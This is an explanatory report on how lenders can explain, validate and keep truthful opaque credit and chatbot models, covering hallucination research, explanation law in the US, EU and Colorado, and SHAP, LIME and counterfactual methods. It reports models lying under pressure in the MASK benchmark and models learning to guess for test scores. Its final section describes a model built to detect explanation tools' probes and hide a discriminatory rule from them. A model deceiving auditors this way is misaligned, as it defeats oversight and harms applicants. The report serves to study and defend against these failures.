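# Explaining, testing and keeping truthful the opaque AI models that firms deploy: what the law expects and what the methods can deliver

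## What would a firm have to know about an opaque model to vouch for its outputs?

Banks, insurers and many other firms now use artificial intelligence (AI) models to make decisions and answer customers. These models learn their behavior from data instead of following rules that people wrote, and often nobody can work out afterwards what rules they learned. A model is opaque, or a black box, when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. A firm that uses an opaque model still has to vouch for the outputs, because it signs the refusal letters and puts its name on the chat window. Regulators and researchers disagree about how much the firm should know about the model before vouching for it, and about how the firm could find out.

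An imaginary lender uses two such models. Its own staff trained the first on past loans to estimate an applicant's chance of default from several hundred inputs, such as income, existing debts and length of credit history. The inputs interact, so a high card balance may count heavily against one applicant and hardly matter for another. The second is a large language model, trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text. The lender rents it to run a chatbot on its website that answers questions about fees, rates and repayments. The company that develops and supplies the model is the provider, and the lender is the deployer, the firm that uses the model in its business.

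### Where the opacity comes from

The scoring model is opaque because it is complex. The lender holds every number in it and can re-run any application, but that isn't enough to understand how the model reaches a score. In a linear regression, a reader can see what each input adds to the result. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors, contrasts this with deep neural networks. In these networks, thousands of parameters, the values that training adjusts, interact in non-linear ways, and nobody can conclusively attribute the output to combinations of inputs. The paper also cites research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once. If that is right, even a decision tree, which consists entirely of readable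 if-then rules, becomes unreadable once it grows large enough.

The chatbot is complex too, and its provider withholds information about it. Most firms lack the money or computing power to build a large language model, so they rent one, and providers may be reluctant to explain how a proprietary model works or what they trained it on. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half of the respondents reported only a partial understanding of the AI they use, because third parties supply the models. Secrecy can make even a simple model opaque. For example, a vendor might refuse to show the short formula behind its credit score.

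Disclosure by the provider would only partly help the chatbot's deployer, because the model would still be complex. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, has 175 billion parameters. Even when a provider publishes a model's parameters, outsiders find it hard to predict the model's behavior or identify its limits.

### "Why" and "how"

The terms "explainability" and "interpretability" dominate the policy discussion, but people use them in conflicting ways. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a person, such as why it recommended accepting a credit application. They define interpretability as the extent to which a person can understand the model's inner workings, and therefore how it arrived at the output. Anyone who can interpret a model can also explain its outputs, but it is possible to explain the outputs without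 being able to interpret the model. Both are matters of degree, so a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to accept the answer "yes, to a certain extent".

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) assigns the two questions the other way round. Its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) uses "explainability" for the mechanisms underlying a system (the "how") and "interpretability" for what an output means in context (the "why"). NIST is now revising the framework that contains these definitions. Meanwhile, a supplier whose contract promises an "explainable" model in NIST's sense could in good faith deliver a description of the model's mechanisms to a lender who needed reasons for individual refusals. From here on, this report uses both words in the FSI's sense.

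### Three things a firm might know

Neither word covers whether the output is right, so it helps to separate three kinds of knowledge: how the model works inside, what a given output depended on, and how often the outputs are right. The lender can have any one of these without the others, though one of the three cases needs a qualification.

A firm can know how often a model's outputs are right without knowing how the model produces them. Suppose the lender runs its scoring model on 10,000 old loans whose outcomes it knows, and finds that about 5 percent of the borrowers with a predicted default risk of 5 percent did default, with a similar match at other risk levels. That is decent evidence about the model's forecasts, at least for people like those who got loans in the past, but it doesn't show how the model reaches them or why a particular applicant scored badly. Similarly, if staff compare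 1,000 chatbot answers with the official fee schedule and find 970 correct, the lender has an error rate but no way of telling which answer tomorrow will be wrong.

A firm can also learn what an output depended on without knowing how the model works inside or whether the output is correct. The lender takes a refused application, raises the income by 15,000 dollars, leaves everything else alone and runs the model again. If the refusal turns into an approval, the refusal depended on income, though the lender still doesn't know whether the applicant would have repaid. Most of the formal explanation methods elaborate on this kind of probing. The lender can test the rented chatbot in the same way, by removing the fee schedule from the documents it supplies with each question, asking again and seeing whether the answer changes. It should ask several times with the schedule and several times without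 it, because a language model can give different answers to identical questions. Even an answer that depended on the fee schedule may misstate the fee.

Staff who fully understand how a model works know what each decision depends on, but not whether the model predicts well. If the lender replaced its scoring model with a tree of six rules, staff could trace every decision by hand, but they would still need to see how the loans turned out to know whether the rules predict default. With complex models, knowledge of the mechanism is normally partial, and it may not show what an output depends on. The lender's engineers may know that the scoring model adds up the results of 800 small trees, and which procedure chose those trees, but be unable to tell from this what caused one application to be refused. They may know in general terms how the chatbot's model generates text, but not whether its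 answer about a late fee came from the supplied schedule or from a web page in the training data.

The inside of a model is still relevant to its reliability. The 970 correct answers cover only questions that somebody thought to ask. NIST notes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, but that it is hard to determine whether an opaque system is accurate, and harder still to keep track as the system evolves.

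### Why language models produce fluent falsehoods

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token given the text so far, draws one at random with the likelier ones favored, appends it, and repeats. The result is sometimes a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues connect hallucinations to the random draw, which occasionally picks an unlikely token that leads the answer astray. Gaps in the training text also cause them, so a firm could not eliminate hallucinations by always taking the likeliest token. If the training text never mentioned someone's birthday, the likeliest date is still a guess, and the model states it as confidently as a date that the text repeated many times.

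Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give this a mathematical form. They compare two tasks: generating valid statements, and sorting statements into valid and invalid. Generating is at least as hard, since a model that generates well could also serve as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Now test that sorter on an even mixture of valid statements and random errors. For a model fresh from its first training stage, in which it learns to imitate a large body of text, the rate of false output satisfies

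$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{sorting error} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements that the model might plausibly produce, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated its probabilities are, which is usually little at this stage. Birthdays show how it works. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays for one right one, so the fraction is tiny. If the training text holds no clue to the date, the sorter can do no better than a coin toss, its error is near one half, and the bound on false output approaches one. A related result concerns facts that occur just once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays do, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes training text free of errors, so real text can only make things worse.

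This problem is especially serious for the chatbot, because the late fee on one lender's car loan is the sort of fact that a general body of text contains once or never. Supplying the fee schedule with the question gives the model something to copy from, but models also contradict text they have been given. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, when the correct answer is 1.

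Later training stages reduce such errors to some extent. Kalai and colleagues attribute those that remain to the way developers grade models. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average, more than "I don't know", so a model tuned for high scores learns to guess. Human raters also encourage guessing, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), because they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

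Some researchers go further and hold that hallucination is unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of it across all inputs. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch between the model's output and the true answer as a hallucination, which would presumably include "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues do not count an admission of ignorance as an error, and they observe that a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. The proof therefore rules out a model that answers every question correctly, but not one that declines to answer when it would otherwise be wrong.

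### Accurate, truthful, honest

That difference also separates accuracy, the extent to which outputs match the facts, from truthfulness, the avoidance of false assertions. Suppose two chatbots each receive 100 questions. The first answers 60 correctly and declines the other 40. The second answers 80 correctly and 20 wrongly. The second is more accurate over all the questions, but it is also the only one that gives customers false answers. A lender might reasonably prefer the first for questions about fees and the second for help with finding a web page.

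Honesty is something else again: asserting only what one believes. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, put the two side by side in logical notation, where $S$ is any statement:

$$\text{Truthful: } \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)) \qquad \text{Honest: } \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S))$$

A firm can check truthfulness by comparing a statement with the facts, but to check honesty it has to find out what the system believes, if "believes" means anything for a language model. Suppose the lender raised its late fee in June and the chatbot still quotes the old figure, however customers word the question. The chatbot is honest, in whatever sense it has beliefs, but it is giving customers a false figure. Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a standard partly for this reason. They also worry that a rule demanding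 only honesty would reward systems for coming to believe convenient falsehoods.

Honesty can be measured, though imperfectly. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats as a model's belief the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it toward a falsehood. The test then puts the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as writing publicity for a client with something to hide, and checks whether it contradicts its earlier answer. A contradiction counts as a lie, but a hallucination does not, because the model has no contrary belief. Of the models whose results the paper charts, none was explicitly honest in more than 46 percent of cases, though those models date from early 2025 or before and the scores are now out of date. The more durable finding is that, across 27 models, more computing power in training went with higher accuracy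 (a rank correlation of 0.87) and somewhat lower honesty (−0.60).

Ren and colleagues complain that developers often present tests of factual accuracy as tests of honesty. A lender that reads "honest" in a provider's brochure should therefore find out whether the provider measured accuracy or honesty. A chatbot could do very well on factual questions and still mislead customers when the lender's instructions tell it to keep them from leaving.

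### Which duty needs which knowledge

How much of this the lender has to know depends on which duty it is trying to meet. There are broadly four duties, and each requires different knowledge.

When a lender refuses someone credit, it has a duty to give reasons, so it must know what that particular decision depended on. Default forecasts don't provide this knowledge, however accurate they are. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find that recent policy documents on AI also expect firms to give affected customers simple explanations of how the model contributed to a decision, and a way to complain.

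The duty to validate is about reliability. NIST, following an international standard, defines validation as confirmation, by objective evidence, that the requirements for "a specific intended use" have been met. Because the use must be specific, a provider's scores on general knowledge tests don't validate a model for answering questions about car-loan fees. Supervisors' guidelines for banks usually also call for validators who are independent of the developers to judge whether a model is conceptually sound, which requires at least some understanding of its inner workings.

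If the lender is a US national bank, different guidance applies to its two models. In November 2026 its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, published a framework for bank examiners that covers both credit decisions and customer service. In a footnote, the OCC (2026) leaves models that neither generate content nor act as agents under its existing principles on model risk, and describes the new framework as more applicable to those that do. (The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence", the US government's new name for AI.) The older principles therefore cover the scoring model, and the newer framework covers the chatbot. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the new framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. The OCC does suggest that controls could be tighter where a failure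 would have more serious consequences, however sophisticated the technology, so a simple program that can move money may need more scrutiny than an advanced model that drafts internal memos.

When the lender advertises, it must make only claims about the product that it can support. If it promises that its assistant gives accurate answers about fees, it needs evidence for that claim as worded before publishing it. Test results on accuracy would not support a promise that the assistant never misleads anyone, and evidence for either claim would not support a promise that the lender can explain each answer.

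The duty to answer for false statements is different in kind, because the lender cannot meet it by knowing more. It arises once a customer has relied on a wrong answer. Legal penalties for lying often depend on an intention to deceive, and Evans and colleagues point out that nobody is sure how to apply that to a machine. They compare the problem to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something that her colleagues know to be false. She has not lied, but one might well say that the company has. The lender's chatbot can likewise repeat an outdated fee whenever the staff who changed it forget to update the schedule. Even a chatbot that tests at 97 percent correct would give about 3,000 wrong answers a year if it handled 100,000 fee questions.

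## When must a firm explain a decision its model made?

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before they used models that their own staff couldn't follow. The European Union and Colorado have newer rules, written with automated decisions in mind. These rules matter mainly for models like a lender's credit-scoring model. They have little to do with a chatbot that only answers questions about fees, because it isn't used to make decisions about people.

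### United States: specific reasons for a refusal

The American duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1974 statute against discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that implements it. It applies to any "adverse action", such as refusing a loan or closing an account. A lender that refuses an application must normally tell the applicant within 30 days of receiving the complete application, and must either state its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Regulation B bars the lender from answering that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The second ban matters more to a lender that uses an opaque scoring model, because a low score is the one reason such a lender can always give truthfully.

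Under the CFPB's official commentary on the regulation, the stated reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If the model marked an applicant down for something with no obvious connection to repayment, the lender must still name it. The lender should probably give no more than four reasons, because a longer list is unlikely to help the applicant. The commentary allows more than one method of identifying the principal factors, and it doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender can cite "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short or how many years would have sufficed.

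In May 2022 the CFPB addressed complex models in Circular 2022-03, a policy statement for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. The bureau said that a lender may not use an algorithm so complicated that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions, and that failing to understand its own methods is no defense. In a footnote, it warned that post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model's output, only approximate the model. A lender that relies on them must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible for some models.

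The CFPB, under new leadership, withdrew the circular in May 2025 along with dozens of other guidance documents. The circular only interpreted existing duties, so those duties remain. The requirement of specific reasons is in the statute, which only Congress can change. The ban on citing a failed score is in Regulation B, which the bureau can change only through formal rulemaking. Neither contains an exception for complex models. Applicants can also sue under the Act, so enforcement doesn't depend entirely on the bureau. Lenders and applicants have lost the circular's explicit warning about post hoc explanations. A court would now have to derive it from the requirement that reasons be accurate, which doesn't seem difficult.

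The bureau has since rewritten other parts of Regulation B. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes a final rule, published in April 2026 and effective from July 21, that removes liability for disparate impact. Under that doctrine, a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking policy that disproportionately affected a group such as women or older applicants, unless the policy met a legitimate business need that no less disparate means could reasonably meet. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts lending programs reserved for particular groups. Cooley lists no change to the duty to give reasons. It adds that state laws and the federal Fair Housing Act may still impose liability for disparate impact, and that using a neutral criterion as a deliberate proxy for a protected trait remains illegal. A lender with an opaque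 model therefore faces less liability under Regulation B for how its decisions differ across groups, but must still explain each refusal.

### European Union: the case of the ten-euro phone contract

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

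A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to conclude or extend a 10-euro-a-month contract with a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her about the logic involved in the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that it had already told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret. It lost in October 2019. By then it had sent CK a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

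The score she received indicated very good credit standing, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford 10 euros a month. Dun & Bradstreet appeared to have explained a different result to her.

The 2019 ruling was final, but the company still told CK nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK sued again, and this time the Vienna court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list included the personal data that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value that CK received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The expert said the company should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna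 court then asked the Court of Justice whether EU law required this kind of disclosure.

On February 27, 2025, the Court ruled that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in reaching the result. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. The word "actually" means that if the company reached one result by equal weighting and sent the operator a different one, it has to explain the difference.

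The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that a company cannot satisfy the duty merely by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. So a lender could publish its entire scoring model and still be in breach. The explanation is meant to help people use their other GDPR rights, to contest certain automated decisions and to have a human intervene, and someone who is sent 800 decision trees is no better able to contest a decision. The complexity of a model doesn't excuse a company from explaining its decisions.

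A counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the outcome, might satisfy the duty. The Court suggested that, for this type of profiling, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. The judgment mentions this only as one option, but *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, treats it as something a company must always include.

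The most natural reading of the judgment is that CK should learn, in general terms, what the process took into account and how this led to her result. The Court does speak of a "genuine right to an explanation as to the functioning of the mechanism", which sounds like a right to learn about a model's inner workings. But it then rejects both the algorithm and the step-by-step account as explanations, and it cites official guidelines under which a company need not disclose the full algorithm. National courts decide how general the explanation can be, and a company that supplied only a single counterfactual would be taking a risk.

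The Court ruled that a company cannot simply refuse to disclose information it considers a trade secret, but doesn't have to give it directly to the customer. It must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* calls the arrangement a first step, since consumers still have no direct claim to the protected information. But somebody outside the company may now be able to compare its explanation with what it really did.

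The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court had already widened this category by holding that a credit agency's score is such a decision if the firm receiving the score draws strongly on it. But if a loan officer seriously weighs the score against other evidence and could well decide differently, the applicant may have no claim under this provision.

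### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act partly closes this gap. Under Article 86, a person can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision need only be based on the system's output, so the right can still apply when a loan officer makes the final decision. The applicant asks the lender for the explanation, even if the lender rents its model from another company.

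The article covers only high-risk systems listed in the Act's third annex. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, and systems that set prices for life and health insurance. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can provide for exceptions. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so CK would have gained little from it. It also won't help many loan applicants soon, because it depends on the Act's high-risk rules, which EU legislators have postponed to December 2027 for credit scoring.

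The phrase "the main elements of the decision" is also vague, and no court has examined it as closely as the Court of Justice examined "the logic involved". It might mean the principal reasons, as in Regulation B, or something less. Either way, it concerns the decision and the system's part in it, rather than how the system computes its output.

### Colorado: notice, account, correction, review

In 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI statute, but it repealed the statute before it took effect. The governor signed its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, in May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, the legislature replaced the old law's duties to manage risks and assess impacts with notices and individual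 rights.

The new Act covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision in areas such as lending, insurance, housing and employment. The technology's output must affect the result and be more than a trivial factor. A lender therefore cannot avoid the duty by having an employee make the final decision, as it could under the GDPR. The Act exempts chatbots that only provide information, as long as nobody markets or configures them for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids using their content for such decisions.

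The lender must give an applicant clear notice before it uses its scoring model on her. A prominent link near the application form is enough. If the lender refuses her, or in some cases if it offers her much worse terms, it has 30 days to send her a plain-language description of the decision and the model's role in it. It must also tell her how to find out the model's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data that went into it. And it must explain her rights to correct factual errors in the data and to have a human reconsider the decision.

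The applicant can correct a wrong income figure but not the score itself, because the Act excludes opinions and predictions from correction. The lender has to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If it offers review, the reviewer must have the authority and training to change the decision, must look at the primary evidence, and must not default to the model's output. The reviewer must also have access to the principal factors behind that output, but not necessarily to source code or model weights.

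The statute's description of the 30-day account does not mention reasons. The legislature left the details to the state's attorney general, whose department published draft rules in August 2026. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require the account to give the principal reasons specifically. "Credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough, but a reference to internal standards would not. If a reason was itself a score, the firm would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. A firm that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would violate the Act.

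That last provision revives much of what the CFPB withdrew in 2025, but at state level and well beyond lending. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concludes that a tool is unusable for employment decisions in Colorado if its vendor cannot supply the principal reasons behind an individual output. The Act gives firms some help by requiring developers to pass on the information that deployers reasonably need for their notices. A developer may withhold trade secrets but must tell the deployer that it has withheld something. One might object that the attorney general has power only to "clarify and implement" the account, and that a duty to give reasons adds to it.

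The wording of Colorado's rules may still change. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* set a public hearing for October 26, with final rules due before January 1. On October 6 the department issued a revised draft. Crenshaw (2026) criticized it on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The draft presumes that a model materially influenced a decision whenever the decision-maker reviewed its output about the person and reached a consistent result. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may reach the same answer independently. He has a point, but the firm can rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review, while an applicant would find it nearly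 impossible to prove from outside how the reviewer reached the decision. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) testified at the hearing and joined two other consumer groups in asking for stronger rules.

The rules may be unenforceable at first, even once they are final. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the 2024 law, and a federal court suspended enforcement on April 27, according to Scace (2026) in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Scace calls this a temporary restraining order. Davis Wright Tremaine, which quotes the order, says the court granted a joint motion from xAI and the attorney general. The order bars the attorney general from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. It also covers any law enacted in the same session to replace the 2024 one. The suit was still open and enforcement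 still suspended in October, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. Since the Act lets only the attorney general enforce these duties and gives individuals no new right to sue, a lender that ignored them in January would face no immediate penalty unless the court had ruled by then. The attorney general has also promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" once enforcement begins, while firms adjust. Crenshaw reports this with some dissatisfaction because the promise isn't binding.

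### California's narrower trigger

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two. California regulates only technology that "substantially replaces" human decision-making. A firm falls outside the rules if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it alongside other relevant information, and has authority to change the result. California's rules also apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in annual revenue, while Colorado has no minimum size.

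California's rules give people more where they apply. The notice before use must describe how the technology works, which categories of personal information affect its output, and what happens to people who opt out. Afterwards, people can request the output and an account of how the system processed their information to generate it. With some exceptions, the business must also either let them opt out in advance or offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The rules do less for loan applicants, though, because they fall under the state's consumer privacy act. That act exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already governs, which probably includes most of what is in a loan application.

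### One refused applicant, three letters

Suppose the lender's scoring model refuses a woman a $12,000 personal loan, with no human involved. Staff have established that the refusal depended mainly on her high credit card balances and short credit history.

In most of the United States, the lender can send a short letter that states the refusal, gives "credit card balances relative to limits" and "length of credit history" as the principal reasons, and includes a standard notice about discrimination that names the responsible federal agency. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and disclose any credit score it relied on. The lender need not mention that a model was involved or tell the applicant how much lower her balances should have been.

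An applicant in Vienna might receive a first letter that gives no reasons. Under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were to apply from November 2026, the lender must tell her promptly that it has refused the loan, that it assessed her creditworthiness by automated means, and that she can ask for a human assessment and contest the decision. If she requests an explanation, the lender has to identify the personal data it used and describe how they led to the refusal. It might add that it would have approved the loan if her card debts had been below 3,000 euros and everything else had been the same, which would be more useful to her than anything in the American letter.

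In Denver, the lender can build on the federal letter. The August draft of Colorado's rules includes almost exactly this case. A creditor that refuses a personal loan and sends a proper federal notice owes no separate account if the notice also explains how to get information about the model and how to use the rights to correction and human review. The American Financial Services Association, which represents lenders, welcomed the draft's standards for such combined notices (AFSA, 2026). A lender that meets the federal deadline, which runs from the date of the complete application, will also meet Colorado's, which runs from the decision. Another of the draft's examples involves a decision for which federal law requires no notice. A bank's model infers that a customer is unlikely to repay an overdue card debt, and the bank sends the debt to collections. The bank would then have to write a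 full account that discloses the inference and the data behind it, namely the customer's location, credit score and payment history.

The lender doesn't have to describe the model's inner workings in any of these letters, but it does have to identify correctly what this particular refusal depended on. Lenders usually get their reasons from a post hoc method. If that method pointed to her card balances when the refusal actually depended on her address, each letter would give her a false reason. She might then spend a year paying off her cards, apply again, and be refused again.

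## Do explanation methods report what the model actually did?

A post hoc explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed. An unfaithful one can sound just as plausible. For example, "high card balances" is a believable reason for refusing almost anyone a loan, so neither the applicant nor the loan officer is likely to notice if the model refused for a different reason.

Three methods are especially common: SHAP and LIME, which are feature attributions and divide an output among the inputs, and counterfactual search.

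### A model small enough to check by hand

Imagine a model that considers only two things: whether an applicant uses a large share of her card limits, and whether her credit history is short. It predicts these default risks:

| | Long history | Short history |
|---|---|---|
| Low card use | 10% | 14% |
| High card use | 18% | 40% |

The lender refuses anyone who scores above 20 percent. An applicant with high card use and a short history scores 40 percent, 30 points higher than an applicant with neither. High card use alone adds 8 points and a short history alone adds 4, so the other 18 points arise only when the two occur together. An attribution method needs a rule for assigning those 18 points to the two inputs.

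### SHAP and its reference group

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which applies a game-theory rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The software starts from a reference applicant, switches her inputs one at a time to those of the refused applicant, and measures how much the predicted risk rises at each step. It repeats this for every possible order and averages each input's effect.

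Take the clean applicant as the reference. If card use switches first, it adds 8 points (10 to 18) and history then adds 22 (18 to 40). If history switches first, it adds 4 points and card use then adds 26. Card use therefore gets the average of 8 and 26, which is 17, and history gets the average of 22 and 4, which is 13. For a model with $n$ inputs, the contribution of input $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

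Here $N$ is the set of all inputs, and $v(S)$ is the prediction when the inputs in $S$ have the refused applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The bracket is the change in the prediction from switching input $j$ to the applicant's value after the inputs in $S$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $j$.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one division of this additive kind has all three of a set of desirable properties. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists them as local accuracy (the contributions add up to the gap being explained), missingness (an absent input gets nothing) and consistency (an input's share doesn't fall if the model comes to depend on it more). Exact calculation is easy for six groups of inputs, which have 64 combinations, but infeasible for 300 separate inputs. The general-purpose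 software therefore approximates by assuming that the inputs are independent, which is rarely true of credit data, and that the model is linear, which complex models are not.

The proof doesn't determine which reference group the lender should use. Suppose the lender compares the same applicant with a group in which half have high card use and nobody has a short history. The group's average risk is 14 percent. Giving everyone the applicant's card use raises it to 18, and adding her short history raises it to 40. In the other order, the short history raises the average from 14 to 27, and card use raises it from 27 to 40. Averaging the two orders now gives card use 8.5 points and history 17.5. The main reason has changed even though the model and the applicant are the same. Both answers are correct for their reference groups, because high card use distinguishes her less from a group in which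 it is common.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, used simulated credit data to measure how often the leading reason for a refusal changes with the comparison group. They trained a model made of many small decision trees and set it to refuse the riskiest 20 percent of applicants. In each of five runs, they compared each of 400 refused applicants with 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen either at random or because the model's trees treated them most like the refused applicant. Switching from the random group to the similar one changed the leading reason for 32 percent of refusals. Errors in the model mattered much less. When the comparison group stayed the same, the trained model and the true risk formula gave the same leading reason for 93 percent of refusals.

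One of their simulated applicants had a recent serious missed payment and was using 53 percent of her card limits. Missed payments were the main reason when she was compared with the random group. The main reason changed to card use when she was compared with people who had payment records more like hers and used 27 percent of their limits on average.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin devised in 2016, fits a simple model that imitates the real one around a single application. The software makes many slightly altered copies of the application and runs the real model on each. It then weights the copies by their similarity to the original, fits a linear model to the results, and reports that model's coefficients as the importance of each input. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write this as

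$$\min_{g}\;\sum_{x'}\big[f(x')-g(x')\big]^2\,\pi_x(x')\;+\;\Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the real model, $g$ the linear imitation, $x'$ an altered copy, $\pi_x$ its similarity to the application $x$, and $\Omega$ a penalty for using many inputs.

Suppose that in the small example the original application has a weight of 1, each copy with one problem removed has a weight of one half, and the copy with both removed has a weight of one quarter. Without the penalty, the best linear fit gives 20 points to card use and 16 to history. These add up to 36, although the real gap is 30, and the imitation puts the applicant's risk at 38 percent instead of 40. If all four combinations have equal weight, card use gets 17 points and history gets 13. The points therefore depend on how fast the weights fall with distance, which LIME's users choose by rule of thumb.

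### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual search tries changes to the application, keeps those that lead to approval, and picks the smallest. Lower card use would reduce the applicant's risk to 14 percent, and a longer credit history would reduce it to 18 percent. Both are under the 20 percent cut-off, so the lender can truthfully cite either change as one that would have led to approval. Nothing in the model favors one explanation over the other, and picking the smallest change requires someone to decide how many dollars of card debt equal a year of credit history. The lender might reasonably choose card use because the applicant can change it this month.

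A major advantage of counterfactuals is that the lender can check them by running the model once more. A counterfactual that passes this check is true of the model, but it doesn't show other routes to approval.

### Fooling the methods, and getting different answers from them

Slack and colleagues showed in 2019 that a dishonest developer could hide the real basis for a model's decisions from both LIME and SHAP. Both methods test a model on altered copies of records, which often look unlike the records of real people. The researchers trained a detector to tell the two apart, then applied a discriminatory rule to real people and a harmless one to the copies.

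One of their tests used German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, with a hidden rule that decided by gender alone. LIME ranked a harmless decoy, the loan rate as a percentage of income, first for 91 percent of the test applicants. SHAP failed to rank gender first for 85 percent. The attack on SHAP was less complete because the disguised model reproduced the hidden rule's decisions for only 80 percent of applicants, compared with 100 percent in the LIME version. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defense against this attack.

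Most lenders don't want to fool their own software, but they may buy a model from someone who does. Even a model that wasn't built to deceive might behave oddly on combinations of inputs that never occur, such as a zero balance on a card that is 80 percent used. Lenders can reduce this risk by switching related inputs together. Sudjianto and Burakov did this with balance, limit and utilization, and their model was about as accurate on the mixed records as on real refused applicants.

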